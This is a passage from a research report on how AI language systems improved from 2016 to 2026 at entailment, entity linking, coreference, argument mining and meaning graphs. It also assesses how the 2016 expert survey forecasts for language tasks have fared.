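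The other shortcut is word overlap. "The councillor thanked the shopkeeper" contains every word of "The shopkeeper thanked the councillor", but neither sentence follows from the other. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from items that a system relying on such surface cues should get wrong. Bowman and Dahl cite it among the evidence that top-ranked systems can fail dramatically on simple cases.

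Other experiments suggest the same. Lappin describes how, in 2021, Talman and colleagues trained BERT on meaningless, corrupted sentences and tested it on normal pairs, then did the reverse. BERT scored unreasonably well both times. Boufouss and colleagues broke each sentence into triples, such as "girl, CapableOf, play", and gave their small model only these, without the original text. It lost only 1.9 points on SNLI, compared with 9 to 14 points on ANLI. An SNLI caption usually describes one visible event, so the triples keep nearly everything the model needs. ANLI's longer passages depend on dates, comparisons and embedded clauses, which the triples tend to lose. High scores on SNLI are therefore weak evidence of how well a system handles such details.

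More recent models may depend less on clues in the hypothesis. De Paiva and colleagues replaced the premise of every mathematical pair with the same unrelated statement, "Right adjoints preserve limits". The four models tested this way correctly answered "neutral" at least 96% of the time. This doesn't prove that the hypotheses contain no clues, because, unlike Gururangan's team, the researchers didn't train a classifier to look for them.

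### Does the answer survive a rewording?

A system that recognises paraphrases should give the same verdict when an item is reworded. Verma and colleagues tested this in 2023 with items from the first three PASCAL challenges, and found that models did not do so reliably. About 44% of the variants they generated automatically were faulty, which shows how hard it is to build such a test by machine.

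In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) made a gentler change, replacing a word shared by the premise and hypothesis, such as "girl", with another that fits both sentences, so that the reasoning and the right label stayed the same. They kept only replacements to which a language model gave at least as high a probability in context as the original word. They read samples of the results, and in the final check they found no variant whose label had changed.

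Models did nearly as well on individual variants as on the originals. Zgreabăn and colleagues then applied a stricter score, which counts an item as correct only if the model answers a minimum share of its variants correctly. Most models could match their original accuracy only when this minimum was about 50%. Above about 60%, their scores fell, most steeply for the two general-purpose models in the study. Models generally had more difficulty with changes to verbs than with changes to nouns or adjectives.

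When the models were right about an original item, they were also right about 97% of its variants, but requiring every variant to be right lowers the score sharply even when errors are rare. If a system has a 97% chance of being right on each of 20 variants and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only 54% of the time. Still, a council would worry about a clerk who accepted Anna's claim about Mill Street and rejected the same claim about Bridge Street. The tested models were mostly from the BERT generation, and the two general-purpose ones, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, were small models from 2024. Larger and later systems may be more consistent.

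### When the people disagree

Some entailment items have no single right answer. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would probably say no, but many pedants and some regulators have said yes. Bowman and Dahl also cite a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, which found that about 20% of items across several entailment datasets were significantly ambiguous.

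Disagreement among readers can make a machine look better than people. A person taking the test reports their own judgement, whereas a trained model can learn which answer the majority usually gives. Suppose one item in five splits readers 60 to 40, and a typical reader agrees with the official label on 97% of the rest. That reader will score about 90% (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.97), while a model that always predicts the majority's answer will score 100%.

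Disagreement also limits how high a system can score, because official labels come from small groups. If readers split 60 to 40 on an item and five of them label it, there is a 32% chance that most of the five will choose the less popular answer. If a fifth of the items were like this, about 6% of all official labels would differ from the more popular answer. A system that always chose the more popular answer would then score about 94%, even if every other label were correct. This is only an illustration, since real items vary in how much they divide readers, but it suggests caution in interpreting the last few percentage points on SNLI.

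Zgreabăn and colleagues found 30 items across three test sets that all of their entailment-trained models got wrong. Annotators had also disagreed on about two thirds of them. In one, two people sign copies of books, and the hypothesis is that they are signing their latest novel. Three of five annotators called it an entailment, presumably because people at signings usually sign their own books. But the premise doesn't establish that the book is their latest, so the models' answer was defensible.

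A better machine would predict both the most common answer and how people's answers divide. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that a popular method of training models to reason, which rewards answers that a program can check, makes them worse at predicting disagreement. Asking models trained on human feedback to think step by step improved their predictions. The study concerns language annotation in general, so the effect on entailment could differ, but it shows that developers can raise scores on questions with one right answer while making models worse at representing the range of human readings.

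### What a sound test would need

Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for a benchmark. The first is that a system that does well on the benchmark should also do well at the task in the same kind of text. The items should therefore cover the full range of language used in that kind of text, and a system shouldn't be able to get near the human score by using clues the test's makers left by accident. SNLI and MultiNLI fail this last requirement.

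Second, the labels should be reliable. A benchmark's makers have to remove careless mistakes and unclear instructions, and properly handle items on which reasonable readers differ. Third, the test should have enough statistical power, which means being large or hard enough to detect the differences that matter. A few thousand items are usually enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes far more items. ANLI's test sets are small by this standard, since with 1,000 items a score near 50% has a margin of about 3 points either way. The set of 279 mathematical pairs is smaller still, and the top two models on it scored 91.0% and 88.5%, a difference of only seven pairs.

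Bowman and Dahl's final criterion is that a benchmark should expose harmful social biases and give no advantage to systems that have them. Otherwise, a system can raise its score by learning the prejudices in its training text. In 2021, they believed that no benchmark for any difficult, broad language task met all four criteria.

Bowman and Dahl also reject the idea that collecting items on which machines fail is enough to repair the tests. Such a collection can leave out skills that the task requires but the target model already has. A new model can also rise in the rankings by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the test lacks the items that would catch them. RoBERTa's 44.4% on ANLI's third round is a score on questions that people wrote to fool a strong model, so it doesn't mean that RoBERTa would misjudge most of the entailments in a newspaper. Defenders of adversarial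 tests argue that they reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests hide, and Bowman and Dahl do see a place for occasional adversarial competitions alongside a standard benchmark.

### Is entailment solved?

De Paiva and colleagues regard entailment as saturated in ordinary language but not in mathematics. They draw on a 2024 paper by Madaan and colleagues, *Lost in Inference*, which found that models' supposed errors are rarely real and mostly occur on items where people might also disagree. If so, human disagreement is the remaining limit on the ordinary-language tests. According to Dikaios and colleagues, *Lost in Inference* also found that these tests could still separate better models from worse ones.

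*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current tests in expert fields such as contracts, tax law and clinical trials also no longer challenge advanced models. In a pilot study, newer models scored 90% to 95% on existing entailment tests with only basic prompting. The researchers suggested that the models may have met the material in training or that the items may be too simple. The high scores would count as real progress only if the second explanation is correct.

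They therefore wrote harder hypotheses that involve prohibitions, conditional claims and rules with exceptions. For example, under the rule "Cars may not enter Mill Street on Saturdays unless the driver holds a permit", learning that the driver has a permit reverses the conclusion. Ordinary prompting left room for improvement on the new items, since a method that combined language models with formal logic performed 11.84% better overall. But the researchers checked that the items were harder by running older entailment models on them, so their check is open to Bowman and Dahl's objection to adversarial tests.

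Lappin takes the opposite view, concluding that models remain well short of people at inference that draws on general knowledge, particularly across specialised fields. His review dates from June 2026, but the evidence in its section on entailment is older. Two of the three studies, from 2019 and 2021, tested BERT. On the third, the 2024 science set, the best model, RoBERTa, scored 77.2. Llama 2, the better of two general-purpose models, scored 51.8 after seeing three examples. Experts scored 89.3, so the models of the time did trail them.

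Even these results are more mixed than Lappin's conclusion suggests. RoBERTa scored within 3 points of the non-specialists. When Sadat and Caragea tested it on an area of computer science it hadn't trained on, its score fell by only about 2 points, which is evidence against a sharp decline on unfamiliar material. The study also didn't test any of the much stronger models of 2026, so it can't show how they compare with experts.

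The mathematical study has a similar limitation. De Paiva and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and several versions of Llama, and their scores ranged from 71% to 91%. The models had the most trouble with neutral pairs. In one pair, the premise was that an object has a certain property "in the nilpotent case", and the hypothesis was that it lacks the property, with no mention of that case. Models tended to ignore the condition and label the pair a contradiction. Some other errors are more debatable. For example, the mathematicians thought that working through "numerous examples" entails working through two, but the models didn't label this as entailment.

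The researchers didn't measure how well other mathematicians would do on the same 279 pairs, so the 91% figure doesn't establish a gap between machines and people. On a separate set of 89 pairs written by GPT-4, the mathematicians agreed with one another 90% of the time. The models made some mistakes that a careful person would find strange. In 3 of 2,312 cases, they didn't label a statement as entailing itself. They also gave different answers for 49 of 495 contradictions when the two sentences were swapped, although the order of the sentences doesn't affect whether they contradict each other. People also make this second mistake, and an earlier study found that human annotators were less consistent than the models.

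The two sides are partly answering different questions. Saturation is a claim about tests, and a test can stop distinguishing between systems before any of them has mastered the task. Lappin's claim is about the ability itself, but his evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. Settling the matter would require testing current leading models and experts on newly written specialist items, with enough labels on each item to show where the experts disagree, and none of these studies did that.

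### What changed between 2016 and 2026

If someone had asked in 2016 whether machines would match people at entailment by 2026, the answer would depend on the resolution criteria. On a standard test of everyday English, machines matched people years before the deadline. If the criteria required consistent verdicts across many rewordings of the same item, the models that Zgreabăn and colleagues tested would fail, and the researchers did not run the tests needed to tell whether stronger models would pass. If the criteria required parity with experts in a specialised field, the 2024 science results suggest the answer is no, and the 2025 pilot on law and medicine casts doubt on that answer without reversing it.

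Models became much more useful in practice after 2019, although scores on MultiNLI stayed flat. The record-setting systems of 2018 and 2019 needed training on a large collection of labelled pairs, and could lose much of their accuracy on pairs from a different collection. By 2025, newer models given a contract or a clinical report and a short instruction could classify most of the test hypotheses correctly. A council that wants to compare residents' letters but has no labelled letters to train on would benefit more from this than from two further points on MultiNLI.

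Progress on paraphrase is harder to infer from this record. Systems became much better at choosing the usual label for a pair of sentences, and some of that gain should carry over to paraphrase because it overlaps with entailment. But the rewording experiments show that a model could judge an item correctly and still misjudge a close variant of it. Forecasters would need to specify whether they are predicting accuracy on single pairs or consistency across many versions of the same claim.

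## How fast did machines improve at linking and structuring text?

Machines got better at both linking and structuring text, but it is harder to judge how much they improved than it was for entailment, because the tests vary more and people agree less about the right answers. The tasks also differ. An entailment test provides the two sentences to compare, whereas a system that links texts has to find the second text itself, among millions of encyclopedia entries or hundreds of letters. A system that structures text has to make dozens of judgements that are consistent with each other.

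### Tying a name to an entry

Entity linking matches a name in a text to its entry in a knowledge base, an organised store of facts about people, places and things. To link "England" in the sentence "England lost on penalties", a system first retrieves a short list of candidates, the entries that "England" might refer to. It then compares the sentence with a description of each candidate and selects one. Here it should choose the national football team, even though "England" more often means the country.

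Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, varied the two steps separately. They drew up lists of 16 candidates in three ways and gave each list to a language model, which had to pick one entry or answer that none fitted. Their material was ZELDA, a suite of nine English test sets that includes news, web pages and social-media posts. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds):

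F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best combination averaged 88.5 out of 100. It used a retriever trained for the task to list candidates and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to choose among them. The retriever alone averaged 82.3. Adding the language model raised the score from 88.2 to 92.3 on Reuters news and from 66.3 to 83.8 on names overshadowed by a more famous namesake.

The same language model did nearly as well, averaging 86.3, when paired with BM25, a simpler method that needs no training and ranks entries by the words they share with the text. Much of this gain therefore came from a general-purpose model that nobody had trained for entity linking. A forecaster who looked only at entity-linking research could easily have failed to predict it.

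Retrieval limits what the second step can achieve. BM25's list lacked the right entry for 9.6% of the names, which accounts for about 10 of the 14 points between 86.3 and a perfect score. GPT-5.4-mini could answer "none" in these cases but did so, on average, only 45% of the time. Polat and colleagues also left out names that have no entry, as is probably true of Mill Street in a small town.

Some of the remaining errors are arguable. For one mention of "Asian Cup", the model chose the entry for the competition in general, while the official answer was the 1996 tournament. The study gives no human score, so it doesn't show whether 88.5 is above or below what a careful person would get.

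Choosing the dictionary sense of an ordinary word, such as "bus", is an older task. According to *Natural Language Understanding* (Navigli, 2018), systems of the 1990s and early 2000s had difficulty scoring above 65%, and the best ones by 2018 scored 72% to 74%. The most frequent sense of an ambiguous word is the right one about two thirds of the time, so the early systems did little better than always guessing it. With a dictionary that made coarser distinctions, the best score was 84%. Changing the dictionary apparently raised scores as much as research had in well over a decade, although the tests differed in other ways too.

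### Recognising one event in two reports

Event coreference is the task of recognising that different phrases refer to the same event. For example, one newspaper may write that the president "announced a new economic policy", and another that "this initiative" will create thousands of jobs. A typical system starts from the words that signal an event, such as "announced" or "closure". It retrieves pairs of mentions that might match, and a trained model scores each pair. The system then merges the likely pairs into clusters, each of which should hold all the mentions of one event.

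The usual measure, CoNLL F1, is the average of three F1 scores that compare the system's clusters with the annotators' in different ways. The usual test is ECB+, a 2014 collection of 982 news articles. *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (2025) compares systems on it. A 2019 system scored 79.5, one from 2021 scored 85.7, and the best of 2023 and 2024 scored 86.4. The paper's main score for its own method is 88.4, but a more detailed table labels that setting "Oracle", which normally means the system uses the answer key for one of the steps. In its other settings, the method scored between 82.7 and 86.2. Without the Oracle result, scores rose by about six points from 2019 to 2021 and by less than one point from 2021 to 2025, much as MultiNLI scores levelled off after 2019.

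Even the score of 86 may partly reflect easy material. In *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets*, Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2026) compared 12 datasets and found that ECB+ has some of the least varied wording, though it was moderately difficult for a rule that simply links mentions with the same main word. Most systems in the 2025 comparison also had an easier task because they started with mentions that people had already marked.

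The Gun Violence Corpus contains reports of many different shootings described in similar words, so it is a useful check on whether a system is mainly matching words. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given a plain instruction, scored 79.2 on ECB+ but 55.8 on this corpus, where the best trained system reached 85.8. Its lower score here suggests that a good score on ECB+ can come largely from matching words. It doesn't show how current models would do, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was several generations old by 2026.

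### Finding support and attack

A system ties a claim to evidence by retrieving passages on the same subject, selecting the sentences that bear on the claim, and judging whether they entail it, contradict it or do neither. Linking one person's argument to another's uses the same last step. Cabrio and Villata (2013), in *A natural language bipolar argumentation approach to support users in online debate interactions*, built a system that made this judgment and then worked out which arguments in a debate remained undefeated.

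They took 200 pairs of arguments from Debatepedia, an online encyclopedia of arguments for and against proposals. Their system recorded a support if one argument entailed the other, and an attack if it did not. It then applied a rule from argumentation theory, under which an argument is acceptable if all its attackers are rejected. In the Mill Street debate, Tom's claim that the closure hurt trade attacks Anna's case. If a third resident replies that Tom's takings fell because his shop was being refitted, the reply attacks Tom's claim and Anna's case becomes acceptable again.

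On 100 test pairs about new topics, the system identified the relation correctly 67% of the time, compared with 62% for simple word overlap. Always answering "support" would have scored 55%. When Cabrio and Villata applied the rule to the system's output, they got the right answer about which arguments to accept 75% of the time. Some errors on single links evidently didn't change the outcome, but others would have reversed it. For example, if the system misses the reply to Tom, it rejects Anna's case.

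Even a perfect entailment system would have missed many of the links. Cabrio and Villata returned to the same debates and collected 320 pairs, including some where support and entailment might not coincide. Only 111 of the 180 supporting pairs were entailments and 100 of the 140 attacking pairs were contradictions, so about a third of all the pairs were neither. For instance, "chewing coca is bad for human health" attacks the argument that it gives an energy boost, yet both can be true. Similarly, Tom's fall in takings counts against the closure but doesn't contradict Anna's statement that most shops took more money.

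Two annotators making these distinctions reached a kappa of 0.74 on a sample of 100 pairs. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. In *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks for Text Exploration*, Cabrio and Villata (2016) later dropped the assumption that a missing entailment amounts to an attack, because two arguments may be unrelated. A council with 200 letters would have 19,900 pairs to compare, most of them unrelated, so this correction matters more in practice than a few points of accuracy.

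### Turning text into facts

Information extraction turns sentences into entries that a program can search. An extraction system finds the names in a text, links them to entries, and identifies which relation from a fixed list holds between them. From "Tom, who runs the hardware shop on Mill Street", it should extract that Tom runs the shop and that the shop is on Mill Street. These facts form a knowledge graph, in which people and things are points and relations are the lines between them.

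The usual measure is F1 over whole facts. If annotators list 20 facts in a document and a system reports 16, of which 12 are on the list, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 67. If the other four facts are also true and the annotators overlooked them, the corrected list has 24 facts, and the same output has a precision of 100%, a recall of 67% and an F1 of 80. The score rises by 13 points although the system is unchanged. Scores also depend on which relations a test includes, so no single series of results tracks information extraction as a whole.

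Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was the boldest attempt to build such a store. His team set out to write everyday common sense by hand in a formal language that a program could reason with. In 1995 Lenat asked in print whether Cyc was necessary, and how far people would get with something simpler that lacked common sense. He guessed that most applications would eventually draw on several sources, including Cyc and neural networks.

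Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, looked back at this guess 30 years later and found that developers had made great progress on many of Cyc's intended uses, including machine translation, speech understanding, grammar correction, finding information and linking separate databases. Much of that progress came from neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs. Lenat had foreseen the importance of knowledge graphs in 1985, but the commercially successful ones, such as Google's, mostly record relations between real people, places and organisations, and leave out the common sense that Cyc was meant to capture.

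Chaudhri and colleagues consider Lenat's question still open. They argue that language models hold their knowledge implicitly and offer no formal guarantees, and that jobs such as calculating income tax still need facts and rules that people can check. They add that simple graphs of facts are too limited for fields like biomedicine, where a drug may raise or lower a gene's activity depending on the context. These are reasonable points, though they come from researchers who are proposing a successor to Cyc. On the narrower question of how Cyc's original uses would be served, Lenat was right to expect a mixture of sources but wrong to expect Cyc to be a regular part of it. In 1995, a forecast of the uses would have been far more accurate than a forecast of the method, which is a reason for caution about proposals that specify a method, such as Drexler's.

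### Drawing what a sentence means

A meaning graph records who did what to whom in a single sentence. In Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), the most widely studied kind, "The council closed the street" becomes a point for the act of closing, with one link to the council as the closer and another to the street as the thing closed. "The street's closure by the council" should give much the same graph. A parser produces the graph by identifying the concepts, choosing a sense for each verb and working out each participant's role. Many current parsers do all of this in a single step, using a neural network that writes the graph as a string of text.

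Smatch, the standard score, compares two graphs by breaking each into small statements and pairing their points so that as many statements as possible match. Roughly, the graph above has five statements, three for its concepts and two for its links. If a parser swaps the roles, so that the street closed the council, three of the five still match and the Smatch score is 60. A parser can therefore score in the 80s and still make serious errors in many sentences.

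The first AMR parser, from 2014, scored about 58. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) gives the best result as 86.1 on the second edition of the AMR collection and 84.6 on the third. Banarescu and colleagues, who introduced AMR in 2013, reported that experts' graphs matched an agreed version at 83 for news and 79 for web text, while newly trained annotators matched one another at 71. The human and parser scores come from different sentences, so they aren't directly comparable. But parsers have probably reached the range where a higher score mostly means following the annotators' conventions more closely.

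General-purpose language models did not bring the jump in AMR parsing that they brought in entity linking. In *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, Ho (2025) gave four small models extra training on AMR graphs. The best, Llama 3.2, scored 80.4 on the third edition, level with a specialised system from 2021 and 5 points behind the strongest system in the comparison. This may be because a model can learn from ordinary text much of what helps in entity linking, such as how to tell a football team from a country, whereas AMR has its own conventions.

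It is also uncertain whether anyone will want such graphs in ten years. In 2018, Navigli listed several rival ways to represent a sentence's meaning and noted that researchers hadn't agreed on one. Most work on AMR still deals with one sentence at a time.

### Mapping an argument, including what nobody wrote

Argument mining turns a text into a map like the one for Mill Street. Lauscher, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2022) describe the usual steps in *Scientia Potentia Est*. The system finds the stretches of text that are part of an argument, labels each one as a claim or a premise, and then decides which ones support or attack others. Researchers normally score each step separately with F1, and a good score on the first two is weak evidence that the links are right.

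People find even the first step difficult. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers to mark the reasons in readers' comments on the New York Times website. Agreement between the pooled answers of independent groups was 0.51, on a scale like kappa's, for where the reasons began and ended, and 0.58 for which side a comment took. The researchers had first asked people to mark explicit claims but gave up, in line with an earlier finding that most claims in such comments are never stated.

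Arguments also leave premises unstated. For example, the argument that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence assumes that house cats have enemies. When other researchers asked people to write down the missing premises in online arguments, the answers varied so widely in depth and content that the researchers could draw only preliminary conclusions. Habernal and colleagues therefore turned the problem into a choice between two premises. For each argument, workers wrote a premise that would lead from the reason to the opposite claim, such as "most house cats don't face enemies", and then changed it as little as possible so that it supported the original claim. Eight rounds of writing and checking turned 5,000 comments into 1,970 questions.

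People answered 79.8% of a sample correctly, and those with extensive training in reasoning answered 90.9% correctly. Knowing the topic made no significant difference. The best of the first systems answered 56% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

A year later, BERT reached 77%, only three points below the average person. Niven and Kao, who obtained that result in 2019, didn't believe it and looked for a shortcut. They found that words such as "not" were more common in the right premises than in the wrong ones, or the reverse, and that BERT could use this to choose answers without following the argument. They then added a second version of every question, with the opposite claim and therefore the opposite answer. Each premise was now right as often as it was wrong, so its wording no longer helped BERT choose, and accuracy fell to chance. The flaw resembles the one in SNLI, but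 here it accounted for essentially the whole advance. A forecaster who revised their estimates because of the 77% in early 2019 would have been misled.

Lauscher and colleagues suggest that supplying a missing premise is difficult because the information isn't in the text, so a system needs its own knowledge of the world. They examined 40 representative papers on computational argumentation and found that 36 used knowledge of language in some form, while knowledge of the world and of the topic was among the least used. Large language models have since learned a lot of this knowledge from their training text. That removes one obstacle, but a model may still supply a sensible premise that isn't the one the writer had in mind.

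### Why progress is hard to date

The table lists the available scores alongside figures for human performance or agreement. The scores use different scales, so only entries in the same row can be compared, and only roughly.

| Task | Measure | Machine scores | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names to entries (ZELDA) | F1 | 82.3 for a trained retriever alone; 88.5 with a language model (2026) | Not measured in the 2026 study |
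| One event in several reports (ECB+) | Average of three F1 scores | 79.5 (2019); 85.7 (2021); 86.4 (2023) | Agreement varies with the annotation rules |
| Support or attack (Debatepedia) | Accuracy | 67% (2013) | Kappa of 0.74 on a related judgement |
| Facts into a graph | F1 over facts | Depend on each test's list of relations | Depends on the same list |
| Sentence to meaning graph (AMR) | Smatch | About 58 (2014); 86.1 (2025 survey) | 71 to 83 |
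| Parts of an argument | F1 for each step | Depend on the scheme | 0.51 for marking reasons |
| Unstated premises | Accuracy | 56% (2018); 77% (2019, through word cues) | 79.8%; 90.9% with training |

Annotation schemes explain many of the gaps. The 12 collections compiled by Zhukova and colleagues differ over whether pronouns count as mentions, whether a mention is "Warren Jeffs" or "polygamist sect leader Warren Jeffs", and whether near-identity counts as identity. ECB+ links two events only if their participants, places and times also match. *Diverse Word Choices, Same Reference* (2026) reports that re-annotating the ECB+ articles under a different scheme multiplied the number of mentions by 3.5 and made the clusters harder to resolve. A better system could therefore score lower on the new version than its predecessor did on the old one. Earlier research reviewed by Zhukova and colleagues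 found that event systems did well only on the collections their developers had used, so a high score may show only when systems mastered one scheme.

Human-level performance is hard to define when people disagree about the right answers. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) reports a task in which three annotators chose the earlier expression that a later one referred back to. All three agreed in 49% of cases and at least two in 83%, so two annotators picked at random would agree only about 60% of the time (0.49 + 0.34/3). A system that agreed with any one annotator 60% of the time would do as well as another annotator, but its score would look like a failure on a leaderboard. The corpora were made to study disagreement, so ordinary text may be easier. Language models tended to have trouble with the same cases as people did. The annotators' agreement was 66% where the models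 agreed with one another and 39% where they didn't.

Errors also accumulate over long documents, as they did over the nine judgements in the Mill Street map. At 95% accuracy per link, again with independent errors, the chance of getting every link right is about 60% for ten links (0.95¹⁰) and 0.6% for 100. At 99% accuracy, those chances rise to 90% and 37%.

The number of links in a document can change the date of an advance by years. Suppose, for illustration, that the error rate starts at 5% per link and halves every two years. After about four and a half years, 90% of documents with ten links would have no errors, but documents with 100 links would take about 11 years to reach the same rate. Two forecasters who agreed about the trend could therefore give opposite answers about a ten-year deadline if one had short letters in mind and the other had long reports.

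Real errors are not independent. They may be concentrated in a few difficult documents, in which case more documents will be free of errors than the calculation implies. But in event coreference, one wrong link can create many false matches. Suppose a collection describes two shootings, with ten mentions of each. Grouping the mentions correctly gives 90 matching pairs. One wrong link that merges the two groups adds 100 false pairs, so more than half of the reported matches are wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo's results on the Gun Violence Corpus follow this pattern, with a recall of 83% and a precision of 35% on one of the three component measures.

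Researchers have fewer long documents to test on, because these take a lot of work to annotate. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026) notes that many collections of long texts are annotated for only a few types of entity to save effort, and some only for the characters in a story. Long documents also don't always contain long-range links, since a name may appear several times on one page and never again. The published scores therefore mostly measure an easier task than connecting a claim on page 3 of a report with a table on page 90, as a council might want to do.

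## What became of the ten-year forecasts made in 2016?

In May and June 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, translating ordinary text and writing a school essay. Some of them gave the probability that AI would be able to do a task within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Their forecasts for the language tasks look either too cautious or roughly right, depending on which version of the question they answered.

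### The survey and its language tasks

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey with three colleagues and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 21% responded. Each respondent gave three numbers for each of four randomly chosen tasks, so someone who worked on images might have answered about translation. Each task drew between 24 and 52 replies.

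These forecasts were quick estimates. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the organisers expected the whole questionnaire, which also covered many other topics, to take 12 minutes, and they asked participants for their "current best guesses".

A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. This standard is easier to meet than everyday use, but it is hard to check. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task without one may be feasible too, since perhaps nobody has tried it.

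AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording and the median answers for every task. Seven of them concern written language or conversation:

| Task | What the machine must do | Median chance within ten years | Median years to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Match a fluent but unskilled human translator for most kinds of text and most popular languages | 50% | 7 |
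| Telephone banking | Serve customers as well as human operators do, without annoying them more | 40% | 6 |
| Factoid questions | Beat a subject expert who has internet access at finding easily searchable facts | 50% | 5 |
| Open-ended questions | Do the same for questions such as why the lights dim when the microwave is on | 50% | 10 |
| Questions without settled answers | Give good answers to questions such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor | 40% | 10 |
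| School essay | Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 25% | 7 |
| Bestselling novel | Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 1% | 30 |

Several of these tasks depend on paraphrase, entailment, linking or structuring, but none tests any of these on its own. To answer a question using the web, for example, a system has to link the question to a relevant page and judge whether the page supports the answer.

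### Two ways of asking the same thing

The two columns come from different groups of researchers. The organisers randomly chose half of the researchers to estimate how likely each task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years version). The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities version). Both versions measure the same beliefs, so the answers ought to agree.

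The two groups disagreed about whether the essay task was likely to be achieved by 2026. The fixed-years group gave it a 25% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within 20. The fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point at seven years and the 90% point at 15, which implies a chance of about 65% at ten years if the probability rises in a straight line between those dates.

Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Only 42 people answered about the essay, so luck in who got which version may explain some of the gap. Across all 32 tasks, though, Grace (2017) found a similar pattern: 16 were given at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years in one version, and 28 in the other. She concluded that the guesses were not very reliable, though still better than nothing.

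The effect varies by task. Levermore (2023) compared the two versions on ten of the tasks, and the fixed-years answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues knew of no clear evidence about which version of the question produces better forecasts, so they combined them. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. This gave 8 years for translation, 9.6 for the essay and 33 for the novel. The paper's summary therefore says that researchers expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026. That date combines the answers of two groups, whose medians were 2023 and 2036.

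Respondents also seem to have favored round numbers. In the fixed-probabilities version, 15 of the 32 tasks have a median of exactly ten years. These tasks range from assembling any Lego set to composing a hit song, so careful analysis is very unlikely to have produced the same median for all of them.

### The first gradings, in 2023

Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities graded the survey in February 2023. He used the fixed-probabilities answers because the fixed-years forecasts were not yet due. He compared what the researchers had forecast for five and a half years after the survey with what developers had publicly shown by a year after that, since a laboratory might need a year to build a system. He judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks, but thought the right number could be anywhere from seven to 15. The researchers' answers implied about nine.

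Levermore then calculated a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. He also tested whether later or earlier dates would have scored better. Shifting every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 according to his summary, or 0.27 according to the body of his post. Shifting them earlier by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. With a factor of 1.2, the score was 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for earlier ones. He took this as modest evidence that the researchers' dates were about right overall.

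Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that Levermore judged met, would have matched the researchers' score of 0.21. But that forecaster would have needed to know the share in advance, whereas the researchers came close to it without hindsight. The researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come first. When Levermore randomly swapped their forecasts between tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. He tried only one random arrangement, and the average over all arrangements is about 0.27, so the researchers' advantage over randomly shuffled forecasts was probably smaller than his comparison suggests.

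The overall score also doesn't show that the forecasts erred in both directions. Levermore thought that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at generating text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. He judged that the three question-answering tasks had been met and the other four language tasks had not. By those judgments, the forecasts for the seven language tasks alone score about 0.27, worse than always saying 50%. Most of that score comes from two tasks he judged met, answering open-ended questions and answering questions without settled answers. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the survey had asked about, so both tasks counted as having only a 10% chance of being met by then.

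The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander published his own grading in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. It matches Levermore's on 31 tasks and differs only on the essay, which Alexander counted as achieved in 2023. He was much more enthusiastic about the result than Levermore. By his count, the researchers were too early on six tasks and too late on six, and they predicted the year of the essay exactly.

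This praise depends on which version of the question is used. Alexander used the fixed-probabilities median, which was 2023. With the other version, the researchers' forecast would have been 13 years too late. His verdict on the essay also matters for Levermore's result, because counting the essay milestone as met would raise the overall Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, nearly as bad as the score from always saying 50%.

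The two graders agree closely, which may make their verdicts seem more certain than they are. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues credit a DeepMind system with beating the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020, but Levermore and Alexander both list that task as unmet. Alexander also dates the transcription of accented speech to 2022 in one table but lists it as unmet in another.

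### What researchers said when asked again

Three later surveys repeated some or all of the tasks, which makes it possible to see whether forecasts improved as the deadlines approached.

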